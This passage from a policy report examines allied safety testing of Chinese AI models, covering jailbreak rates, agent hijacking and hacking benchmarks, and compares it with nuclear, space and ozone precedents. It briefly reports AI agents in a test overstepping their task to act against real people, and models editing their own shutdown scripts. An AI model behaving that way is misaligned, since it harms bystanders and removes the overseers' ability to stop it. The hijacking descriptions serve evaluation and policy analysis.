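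Chinese companies also get the results later than American ones. An American developer that agrees to a test before release can fix a fault before anyone else uses the model. DeepSeek and Zhipu had already published their weights when CAISI's findings came out. Moonshot had four days between the K3 report and its planned release of the weights, too little time to retrain the model but enough to postpone the release.

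### What the testers found

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

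CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions to divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow the planted instructions, the figure that Remler cited. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. CAISI's announcement gives only the ratio, so the underlying rates could be 12% and 1%, or 96% and 8%.

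The British institute has examined DeepSeek's cyber safeguards only in passing. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 with older closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but safeguards barely hindered the tests of either model.

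The institute mainly wanted to know how long defenders have before dangerous abilities become freely available. For each open model, it found a closed model that did about as well and counted the months between their releases. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (February 2026), so it was four months behind. On the main simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before it. In the institute's tests of models from the first nine months of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

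At advertised prices, a full-length run against a simulated network cost about $85 with the American model Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese model V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6, although extra attempts don't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

The joint report on Kimi K3 covers two tests. The first, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the last stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target, while the most capable American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

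The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended businesses by itself if somebody told it to and gave it a way into the network. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the test did not penalise actions that would have set off an alarm.

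K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. CAISI had drawn a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2 six days earlier, and found that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. But GLM-5.2 may have been more resistant than other Chinese open-weight models to jailbreaks and agent hijacking, the two weaknesses CAISI had criticised most strongly in DeepSeek.

Allied testers have also had safety failures. The British institute reported in August 2026 that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone well beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and could not resume most of its work until about the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company accused of carelessness could reasonably bring this up.

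### Are the comparisons fair?

*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own systems in 2025 rather than through the company's service. The tests therefore left out any filters DeepSeek runs, so the 94% figure could be too harsh for DeepSeek's own app. It is a fair measure of what a criminal could do with the model, because a criminal would also run it without the filters.

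Three of the four American models that CAISI compared with DeepSeek were closed. The fourth, gpt-oss, can be downloaded by anyone, so comparing it with DeepSeek would be the most informative. But the 8% in CAISI's announcement covers the American models together, so it can't show how much of the gap is due to Chinese carelessness and how much to open release.

For the K3 test, the institutes had the American models' system-level safeguards switched off so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. This made the comparison of abilities fairer. With the safeguards off, the American models carried out the same attacks as K3, and were more successful. They are safer for the public because their developers keep those safeguards on and control access to the models. Moonshot loses the ability to do either when it publishes the weights.

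K3's position on CAISI's overall scale of cyber ability is also less certain than the other models' positions, because it depends on ExploitBench alone. This makes estimates of how many months K3 was behind less certain too.

Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, introduced the DeepSeek report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". President Trump's AI Action Plan had told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models and to assess the state of international competition, and the announcement accordingly covers cost and market share as well as jailbreaks. None of this makes the 94% figure wrong, but a Chinese executive could easily take the report for an advertisement for American companies.

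The British institute described much the same problem without presenting it as a rivalry between China and the United States. It compared open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, even though both open models in its published results were Chinese. It also described the benefits of open weights before the risks. DeepSeek or Zhipu would find this approach much easier to accept, though that doesn't mean they acted on the results.

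CAISI also measures censorship. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. In a later test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI (2025) gave models a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of party talking points they agreed with. American buyers may want these results, but Chinese developers can't change this behavior for users in China without breaking the country's content rules. Publishing the censorship results in the same report as the jailbreak results makes the jailbreak results easier to dismiss.

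### What Moonshot and Zhipu did next

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, exactly three months after the joint report on K3. During training, the new model's ability to find and exploit software flaws kept rising. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced this to security material in the training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the general coding work.

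Moonshot used its own test to measure the effect of the cuts to K3.1 Pro's hacking skills. In the test, a model must turn recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel into working attacks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released version on 81%. K3 had succeeded on 33.3%. The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and the released model still succeeds more than twice as often as K3 did.

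Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). By Moonshot's own account, K3.1 Pro was still behind the best closed models. The cuts to its hacking ability also lowered its score from above that of DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash (85.7%) to below it. But staying behind the frontier is a weak limit, because it rises whenever another developer releases a model that is better at hacking. It also treats closed and open models as equivalent, even though an attacker whom Anthropic would block from its closed models can download K3.1 Pro and use it freely.

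The cuts seem to have done Moonshot little commercial harm. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on one coding test, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Still, Moonshot gave up some ability and published a comparison of the model with and without the cuts, which few developers anywhere have done.

Zhipu instead increased its model's cyber ability and was more careful about the release. On 14 August it announced GLM-5.3 but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Until then, only selected security partners could use the model's full release in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber ability had grown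 "faster than we expected". But it must have expected some improvement, since Axios reported that it had deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks.

Zhipu released GLM-5.3's weights on 25 August, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a full two weeks of tests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also contrasts Zhipu's temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking. Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. The delay gave defenders a little time to use the model to look for security flaws before attackers had it. It would have improved the model itself only if the tests led Zhipu to change it.

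### Why did they do it?

The order of events leaves several explanations open.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 June | Zhipu releases GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model |
| 7 July | Reuters reports that China's commerce ministry has met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss restricting Chinese models |
| 17 July | CAISI criticises GLM-5.2's safeguards against hacking and biological misuse |
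| 23 July | The American and British institutes report on Kimi K3 |
| 14 August | Zhipu announces GLM-5.3 and holds back the weights |
| 16 October | China proposes export controls on AI technology for malicious code |
| 23 October | Moonshot announces the cuts in Kimi K3.1 Pro |

Allied criticism came shortly before both changes and concerned the same danger. Zhipu also seems to take seriously at least some of the measurements the allied institutes use. Its model card gives ExploitBench scores of 24.4 for GLM-5.2 and 32.2 for Kimi K3, almost exactly what the institutes had reported three weeks earlier. Zhipu either got nearly the same results independently or borrowed figures it thought were sound.

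But Zhipu published those scores to promote its model. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, and Zhipu boasts in the model card that the model more than doubles its predecessor's results on such tests. An awkward side effect of publishing comparisons of dangerous abilities is that developers can compete on them. The institutes' finding that K3 was "significantly below" the best American models at hacking was reassuring about safety, but a competitive engineer could read it as a target.

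Western criticism of GLM-5.2 also began before any of the official reports. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described security researchers' concerns on 25 June, nine days after the model's release, and cited tests by two private companies. If outside criticism influenced Zhipu, only some of that criticism came from governments.

**Chinese regulation** is at least as plausible an explanation. Zhipu attended a commerce ministry meeting in July, more than a month before GLM-5.3 was released. The ministry's October draft rules closely match Moonshot's cuts to its training data, but the draft was published only a week before K3.1 Pro, too late for Moonshot to remove the data and retrain the model. Moonshot would have had to hear about the rules in advance. That is quite possible, since Chinese officials often consult companies before they publish a draft,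 but reports of the July meeting did not name Moonshot.

**Fear of bans** probably mattered more to Moonshot. Constantin reported that in July the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reported that by mid-August the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open-weight models, and that the White House was drafting plans to make other countries choose between American and Chinese AI. If a Chinese company's model enabled a serious cyberattack, Washington would have its best argument for a ban. Making the model worse at hacking weakens that argument but doesn't address the accusation over chips.

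Pressure from customers was partly in the opposite direction. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after the guardrails on American models stopped them from helping. A capable model that rarely refuses is useful to defenders like these, and Zhipu advertised GLM-5.3 to them as an "open shield". Zhipu also had reason to impress investors. Its market value had risen from $7 billion at its stock market launch in January to about $65 billion by mid-July, according to CAISI. Commercial motives explain why Zhipu built the ability much better than they explain why it delayed the weights.

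The simplest explanation is that both companies tested their own models and were alarmed by the results, while two governments were threatening to act. Their own tests showed that the models could hack, so they did not need CAISI to find this out. The allied reports may have made the results harder to ignore, especially for Moonshot, but the evidence for this is little more than the timing.

DeepSeek's record is even harder to interpret. A year after CAISI's report, a Chinese safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). By then DeepSeek had also faced a year of domestic pressure, and many developers were improving their safeguards against misuse.

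### The alleged backdoor in Claude

Chinese organizations have also raised security concerns about American models. A Chinese vulnerability database listed an alleged backdoor (a hidden way to gain access or control) in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned Claude internally. Alibaba sells competing models, and Anthropic had already barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services, so the ban is weak evidence that Alibaba's engineers believed the allegation.

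Chinese evaluators are less able to check such a claim than CAISI was with DeepSeek, because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private and nobody in China can download the model and study it. Even with the weights, they could not rule out hidden behaviour, because there is no reliable way to prove that a large model has none. American testers face the same problem with Chinese models, although they can at least download and study those with public weights, such as DeepSeek's.

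An American reader will probably dismiss the Claude allegation as a move in a trade dispute. A Chinese reader who has seen Lutnick's comments on "adversary AI" has similar grounds to dismiss the DeepSeek report. The sensible response to either claim is to ask whether someone else can repeat the finding. Anyone with enough chips can repeat CAISI's tests on public benchmarks, but not those on the private benchmarks it built with universities and other agencies.

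### When does a foreign test help?

A Chinese developer can use an allied test if it can reproduce the result and act on it. Developers can reproduce ExploitBench results because Carnegie Mellon University has made the test public. They can also act on a finding that a model helps to build cyberattacks, as Moonshot did by changing its training data. But CAISI's estimate in May 2026 that China's best models were roughly eight months behind gives a safety team nothing to fix, and may encourage managers to give the team less time.

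Who runs a test also affects how easily a developer can dismiss the results. DeepSeek had paid Concordia, a Chinese organisation, for its assessment, so it could hardly dismiss the unflattering results as American propaganda. Allied institutes might therefore have more influence if Chinese evaluators repeated their tests, which is easier when both groups use Inspect.

Timing would be fairly easy to improve. Security researchers commonly tell a software company about a flaw privately and give it time to respond before they publish. CAISI could do the same for Chinese developers, at least for faults in safeguards, without revealing its private test questions. This would help most in the days between a model's launch as a service and the release of its weights, a gap that both K3 and GLM-5.3 had.

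Allied influence would be easier to see if a Chinese developer fixed a fault that only allied testers had pointed out. GLM-5.2's resistance to agent hijacking is not such a case. CAISI had criticised DeepSeek for its vulnerability to hijacking nine months before GLM-5.2 came out, but Chinese warnings about OpenClaw had also covered this weakness in March 2026, three months before the release.

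## What happened when earlier safety cooperation left rivals out?

Of four well-known precedents, only the treaty that protects the ozone layer offers good evidence that penalties on outsiders improved their safety practice. Any country could escape those penalties by joining. In the other three cases, which concern nuclear weapons, nuclear power and space, outsiders' practice depended mostly on what they had to lose and how easily they could learn from others.

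### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. Nobody can arm the weapon without the right code, and later versions of the lock disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses. The lock is meant to stop a thief or a rogue officer from using the weapon, but preventing an explosion in a fire requires changes to the warhead itself.

President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962. Many of the weapons were at allied bases, so the locks were partly a safeguard against the allies themselves. That December, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech meant partly for Soviet listeners. The Americans wanted the Soviet Union to copy the idea, but they kept the circuits secret. The Soviets later fitted their own coded locks. It is unclear how much the American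 example mattered, because Soviet leaders already had reasons to distrust officers with nuclear weapons.

Other nuclear states got less help. China asked for the technology in the 1990s, but the Clinton administration refused because the details could have revealed too much about American warheads. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent about $100 million since 2001 helping Pakistan guard its arsenal. The United States supplied helicopters, night-vision equipment and training, but no locks. One obstacle was the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids helping a country like Pakistan make nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials were also wary, suspecting that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for turning their weapons off.

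Both countries still had safeguards. Pakistan says it developed its own coded locks, and China for decades kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which makes unauthorised use difficult even without electronics. Outsiders can't check how good either arrangement is, so they can't tell how much less safe the American refusals left the two arsenals.

### Ding's argument about complexity

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why states share nuclear safety technology with some countries and withhold it from others. Friendly relations do not explain the pattern well. The United States publicised the locks on its nuclear weapons within weeks of the Cuban missile crisis, yet refused to share the technology with China when US-Chinese relations were much better than US-Soviet relations had been in the crisis.

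Ding's explanation is based on how complex the technology is. A state gains if its rival's weapons are less likely to go off without orders, but it doesn't want to improve those weapons or reveal how its own work. With a simple device, it can help reduce that risk without doing either. For example, if it suggests putting a coded lock on the arming circuit, the rival's competent engineers can do the rest by themselves.

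A complex device is different because much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning people learn it by practice and can't easily write it down. Later American locks were buried deep in the warhead, so anyone explaining how to install one would have had to discuss the warhead's design. Scientists on both sides would have needed long contact and enough trust to judge what they could safely say. American and Russian weapons laboratories built that kind of contact in the 1990s and worked together for years on securing nuclear material. Similar exchanges with Chinese laboratories ended in the late 1990s amid American accusations of espionage.

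The early success has two caveats. A government that trusts its locks may spread its weapons more widely or keep more of them ready to fire, which is a form of risk compensation. It may also install locks without using them properly. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, said the unlocking code for Minuteman missiles was all zeros for years, though the Air Force disputed this.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, including Ding, 2025) cites US-Soviet cooperation on nuclear safety as evidence that rivals can work together on matters central to their competition. It compares 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents and finds at least moderate agreement about every major category of AI risk except privacy. The two sides therefore have something to discuss, but Ding's own argument suggests that agreeing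 about a danger isn't enough if the remedy is hard to explain without revealing secrets.

Some AI safety ideas are as easy to share as the early locks were. Chinese officials seem to have needed only published examples to warn developers about models that edit their own shutdown scripts. Sharing other methods would require the kind of contact that ended in the 1990s.

### Reactor operators after Chernobyl

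The nuclear power industry included rivals in its safety cooperation. Soviet and Western operators joined the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) on the same terms, although the Cold War was not yet over. WANO was founded on 15 May 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. About 150 organisations that ran nuclear plants in 31 countries met in Moscow to sign its charter, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NUCLEAR EXPERTS UNITE TO PREVENT FUTURE ACCIDENTS* (1989). They planned to exchange information faster, share a database and put the staff of different plants in direct contact.

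World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO* traces many of the association's methods to a body that US operators had set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The most important is peer review, in which experienced staff from other plants visit a site, watch how people work and tell the managers what they would change. An international team carried out the first one in 1992 at Paks in Hungary, according to WANO's *Our history*. Paks has Soviet-designed reactors, so people from both sides of the Cold War were soon inspecting the equipment that had worried Western governments most.

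Operators had a selfish reason to help each other. Chernobyl damaged public support for nuclear power even in countries that had never bought a Soviet reactor, and another accident would have done so again. WANO's *Safety is everyone's business* describes the founders as setting aside "their competitive and regional differences". This is WANO's flattering account of its own founding, and there was probably little competition to set aside. A plant in Ukraine and one in the US state of Georgia sell electricity to different customers, so neither loses anything when the other runs well.

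It is hard to show that the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) made reactors safer. Plants in the former Soviet bloc improved after 1989, but Western governments were also paying for upgrades, and the European Union made Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia agree to close their riskiest reactors as a condition of membership. The owner of Japan's Fukushima plant was a WANO member when the plant had a catastrophic accident in 2011. Afterwards, WANO made its reviews more frequent.

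A reactor similar to Chernobyl's had a serious accident near Leningrad in 1975, and Soviet officials did not properly pass on the lessons to Chernobyl's staff. Exclusion by the West did not cause the Chernobyl disaster, and an excluded country's own secrecy can do as much damage as anything its rivals withhold. Chinese AI developers who don't publish their test results are keeping them from each other as well as from foreigners.

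The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) still has a broad membership, linking 115 operators in 34 countries, with regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*. World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows* describes WANO's mission as maximising safety regardless of geopolitics.

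Peer review among AI developers would require them to let rivals' engineers watch them work. Zhipu and Anthropic compete for customers, and an engineer who spent a week watching Anthropic test a model would learn a good deal about how it builds one. The institute network is better suited to peer review because its members don't sell models. Chinese evaluators could take part in reviews of testing methods without any developer opening its laboratory to a competitor.

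### Space and the Wolf Amendment

Space policy is the closest precedent for the current treatment of China. Since 2011, the Wolf Amendment in American spending laws has barred NASA and the White House science office from spending money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way" with China or Chinese-owned companies. NASA also can't pay to host official Chinese visitors.

The ban covers only bilateral contact, so American and Chinese officials can meet in larger groups. NASA can also exempt a particular activity after consulting the FBI. Under the text of a January 2026 spending bill, published by GovInfo, NASA must certify that the activity carries no risk of passing sensitive technology or data to China and won't knowingly involve officials whom the United States has linked directly to human rights violations. It must also notify Congress and the FBI at least 30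 days in advance. Still, Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment* reports that, in practice, the law has completely stalled talks on cooperation between the two space agencies.

#### Did the ban create a rival programme?

The 2011 amendment came too late to explain why China wanted its own space station, Tiangong, although Space Daily's *China was effectively shut out of the International Space Station* (2026) presents the station as a result of it. In 1992, China approved a plan for human spaceflight whose final stage was a space station, and it launched its first small orbiting laboratory in September 2011, five months after the amendment became law. The United States had also kept China out of the International Space Station before 2011, so that earlier exclusion may have strengthened China's wish for its own station.

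The ban did not stop China's space program from advancing. China has since brought back the first soil samples from the far side of the Moon, and it plans a permanent lunar settlement by 2040, according to CNN's *This year could mark a space-race tipping point* (2026). American lawmakers have responded by declaring a new space race. The ban has also inconvenienced American scientists. When China offered foreign researchers samples from an earlier Moon mission, NASA had to go through the certification process before scientists it funded could apply for them.

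#### Collision warnings

Satellites travel so fast that even a small piece of debris can wreck one, and each collision creates more debris. When two satellites are about to pass close to each other, their operators need to agree which one will move, because moving both could cause a collision.

For years, NASA and its Chinese counterpart could hardly coordinate to avoid satellite collisions. Alvin Drew, NASA's director of space sustainability, described their contact as "extremely crude: emails and dropboxes", according to The Space Review's *Opening lines of communications for space safety*. When NASA expected a close approach, it would write to say that it would move its own satellite and ask the Chinese not to move theirs. Often nobody replied. Once, the Chinese satellite moved anyway, luckily without harm.

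The 30-day notice period is too long for such cases, because operators usually learn of a close approach only days ahead. NASA could in principle certify a standing channel for warnings. Drew blamed "political and legal reasons" for the poor contact, so the amendment was probably part of the problem, but it can't explain why the Chinese agency ignored the notes it did receive.

In late 2021 China complained to the United Nations that Starlink satellites had twice passed dangerously close to its Tiangong space station. The United States replied that China had never contacted it about the approaches and that they had posed no risk to the station. An article in The Space Review argues that both encounters took place, which doesn't contradict the American reply, since that reply disputed the danger. A working hotline would have let the two sides settle the dispute before it reached the UN.

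China's practice has been mixed. It has left a growing number of upper rocket stages in orbits where they will stay for more than 25 years, the limit in a long-standing international guideline, and some have broken up or shed debris. Its most damaging act was destroying one of its own satellites in a 2007 weapons test, four years before the amendment. The number of abandoned stages rose as China hurried to launch large constellations of satellites, and the guideline is public, so the ban on NASA advising China doesn't explain the debris.

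Then, at the start of October 2025, the Chinese agency warned NASA of a close approach, asked it not to maneuver and offered to move instead. Drew said that had never happened before. The Space Review notes that China may have become sincerely interested in keeping space usable, or may just have more satellites to lose now. China was reminded of the danger the next month, when its engineers found tiny cracks in a window of the Shenzhou-20 spacecraft. *Space situational awareness in Southeast Asia* (Tsyrulneva, 2026) recounts that China blamed debris and carried out its first emergency return mission.

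The amendment was in force both when China ignored the notes and when it began to send its own, so it can't explain the change. China's growing stake in space explains it better. Its growing stake in AI may have a similar effect, now that Chinese models are close to the frontier.

#### How much of this is due to exclusion?

Poor communication between satellite operators extends beyond America and China. When Amazon's staff called a Korean operator about a possible collision, the person who answered said they hadn't ordered anything from Amazon. The company had contact details for only half of the roughly 1,500 working satellites that pass through the orbits it planned to use for its own constellation.

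A manager at GalaxySpace, a Chinese satellite company, had the same complaint. He said he always knew whom to contact about radio frequencies but not about satellite operations. That is because the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that includes both countries, coordinates frequencies, while no equivalent body exists for avoiding collisions. The lack of such a body seems to have done at least as much harm here as the exclusionary rule.

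Russia is also an adversary of the United States, but the Wolf Amendment doesn't apply to it. In July 2026 the head of the Russian space agency said it would begin more detailed coordination of satellites with NASA to avoid collisions, according to AiF's *Роскосмос и NASA начнут координацию спутников для избежания столкновений* (2026). The two agencies already had decades of experience running a space station together, but the comparison suggests that hostility alone doesn't prevent this kind of safety work.

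The need for cooperation on avoiding collisions in orbit keeps growing. Starlink satellites made nearly 50,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2024, or about 270 a day. Sayers (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle* that the company's proposed solution depends on cooperation from rivals. Unofficial contacts also continue. In November 2026, a Russian, a Chinese and an American expert proposed a system for removing large dead objects from orbit, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The American founded a non-governmental organisation, so the proposal does not commit the US government.

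Better warnings have not ended the military competition. China tested a new anti-satellite weapon in October 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *China just tested a mysterious satellite-smashing weapon in Earth orbit* (Wall, 2026). Few details of the test are public.

Americans still disagree about the amendment. At the debate that Payload covered, Dean Cheng of the Potomac Institute argued that China's military is closely tied to its space programme and that China values transparency less than the Soviet Union did. Dan Hart of the Atlantic Council replied that other rules already protect sensitive technology, and that under the amendment even small projects require a major policy change. Hart's argument is stronger for collision warnings, which reveal little beyond a satellite's path, while Cheng's is stronger for joint missions.

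The Trump administration has proposed a rule that would effectively extend the Wolf Amendment's ban to all federal agencies and everyone they fund, according to *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), in which the Chinese state newspaper Global Times recounts a Washington Post report. The rule was due to take effect in December 2026. University researchers who study AI safety with federal money would presumably lose their Chinese co-authors, even if their work had nothing to do with building stronger models.

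### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. CFCs were widely used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. A country that stayed out could have kept making them and even attracted factories from countries that joined.

The negotiators dealt with this by restricting trade with non-members. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members. Later, they also stopped exporting CFCs to non-members and importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by proving that it met the treaty's limits. The restrictions therefore depended on what a country did about CFCs, not on whether it was an ally.

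China and India were the most important countries outside the Montreal Protocol. Both expected hundreds of millions of people to buy their first refrigerator, and neither thought it should pay to fix a problem that rich countries had caused. The treaty already gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply. In 1990 the members added a fund to cover those countries' costs, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the treaty.

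The economist Scott Barrett gives the trade restrictions much of the credit for this, and they closely fit the theory of clubs that penalise outsiders. They probably mattered most to exporters such as South Korea, whose companies sold refrigerators and cars abroad. China and India had large home markets and held out until they were offered money, so the fund probably mattered more to them. The restrictions and the fund arrived so close together that nobody can separate their effects with much confidence.

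The treaty's goal was also easier to achieve than an AI agreement's would be. Chemical companies, led by DuPont, were developing substitutes for CFCs that they could make money from, so a country could give up CFCs and still have refrigerators. If China agreed not to release models above a certain level of hacking ability, its companies might have no harmless substitute to sell instead.

Membership in the Montreal Protocol did not guarantee compliance. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Other foreign scientists used air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, without needing permission to enter a Chinese factory. The emissions then fell sharply.

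Haydn Belfield proposed something similar for AI in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). An international agency would check how each state regulates frontier AI, and only states that met the standard could import the most advanced chips. This could put strong pressure on states to comply because, as Belfield points out, many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies in the world, whereas each of the nuclear-related goods that governments control has between six and 59 manufacturers.

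The present controls withhold chips from China without offering them in return for regulation. Belfield's scheme would give China a reason to regulate its developers, provided that China believed the chips would arrive. Its leaders might not believe that, and threats to withhold chips work poorly against a country that is trying to stop needing foreign ones. Belfield also acknowledges that his ideas would be much less compelling if better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. Zhipu says it has done this with GLM-5.4.

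### Comparing the cases

The table sets the four cases beside AI cooperation as it stood in late 2026.

| Case | Did outsiders need the members' market? | Could outsiders join? | Could members share safety without capability? | Did harm cross borders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon locks | No | There was nothing to join | Yes for simple locks, hardly for complex ones | Yes |
| Reactor operation | Very little | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
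| Space | Less and less | No, apart from case-by-case exceptions | Yes for collision warnings, much less for joint missions | Yes |
| Ozone | Yes, especially exporters | Yes, with money and extra time for poorer countries | Yes | Yes |
| AI | For chips, though China is trying to need them less | China has no clear route | Partly | Yes |

Harm crossed borders in every case, which gave members an interest in outsiders' safety but can't explain why only some outsiders improved. The cases differed in how much the outsider itself stood to lose. China, for example, took collision warnings more seriously once it had a crewed station and its own satellite constellations in orbit.

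Market access gave members influence over outsiders only in the ozone case, and only because outsiders could join the treaty. If the treaty had permanently excluded China, China would have lost some trade and kept using CFCs. The chip controls offer China no similar way to escape the restrictions, so AI currently looks more like the space case than the ozone case.

Whether members can share safety methods without sharing capabilities seems to matter most when outsiders can't join. The Soviet Union could hear McNaughton's speech without being a member of any group, and China could get the institute network's manual and the British testing software in much the same way. But for the complex methods, there is no good substitute for people working together and trusting each other. The Wolf Amendment prevents such collaboration, and so would the rule that would extend it.

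The table covers only four cases, chosen because they are well known, and it leaves out some of the causes of each. For example, the end of the Cold War helped reactor operators a great deal.

### Where AI differs

AI develops much faster than any of these technologies. Reactor operators took three years after Chernobyl to found their association and another three to carry out its first peer review. Moonshot released Kimi K3 and its successor about three months apart. Belfield notes that the international regime for nuclear energy took decades to establish, and if AI followed a similar timetable, most current models would be obsolete before anyone agreed how to inspect them.

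Private companies also make most of the important decisions about AI. Kennedy could order locks for American nuclear weapons, but a president who wants a developer to change its model needs a law or the company's consent. Private competitors can cooperate on safety when an accident would hurt them all. Amazon and SpaceX compete to sell satellite internet, yet they share their satellites' planned movements because a collision could ruin the orbits both depend on. AI companies have a weaker incentive to cooperate, because a disaster could bring strict rules for the whole industry but a company might still expect to gain from a rival's embarrassment.

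Verification is weaker for AI than it was for ozone or reactors. Scientists can measure CFCs in the air, and a visiting engineer can watch a reactor's control room. Rendall and colleagues call assessments of AI capabilities imprecise and often wrong. Tests of a released model also can't show how its developer is training the next one.

Weak verification hinders some kinds of cooperation more than others. The ozone treaty was a bargain, so its members needed to know whether others were keeping to it. The Americans never needed to check that the Soviets had installed locks, because they gave up almost nothing by describing the idea and had asked for nothing in return. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, although neither can inspect the other's command systems to confirm it. An agreement to slow down frontier AI would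 be much harder to sustain on trust, because a side that kept its word could fall behind one that cheated.

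## Can allies share safety methods with a rival without strengthening it?

Allies could probably share some safety methods with China at little risk, especially incident-reporting formats, risk-management procedures and research on checking claims about AI systems. Tests for dangerous abilities are riskier to share, because a developer can use them to train those abilities into a model. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold official talks on AI and set up a channel for incidents, but there is no public sign that either has given the other a testing method.

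### Four areas and four risks

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compare four areas of technical work. They consider four ways in which cooperation could go wrong:

- It could make the most advanced AI systems more capable, whoever builds them.
- It could help the rival catch up.
- It could expose other secrets. A joint study of AI cyberattacks, for example, might require a country to describe the weak points in its own networks.
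- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software.

The table condenses their assessment.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help for the rival | Exposed secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about AI systems) | Unlikely for most methods | Avoidable if checks cover only known facts | Possible if inspectors enter data centres | A hidden flaw could let a country fake compliance |
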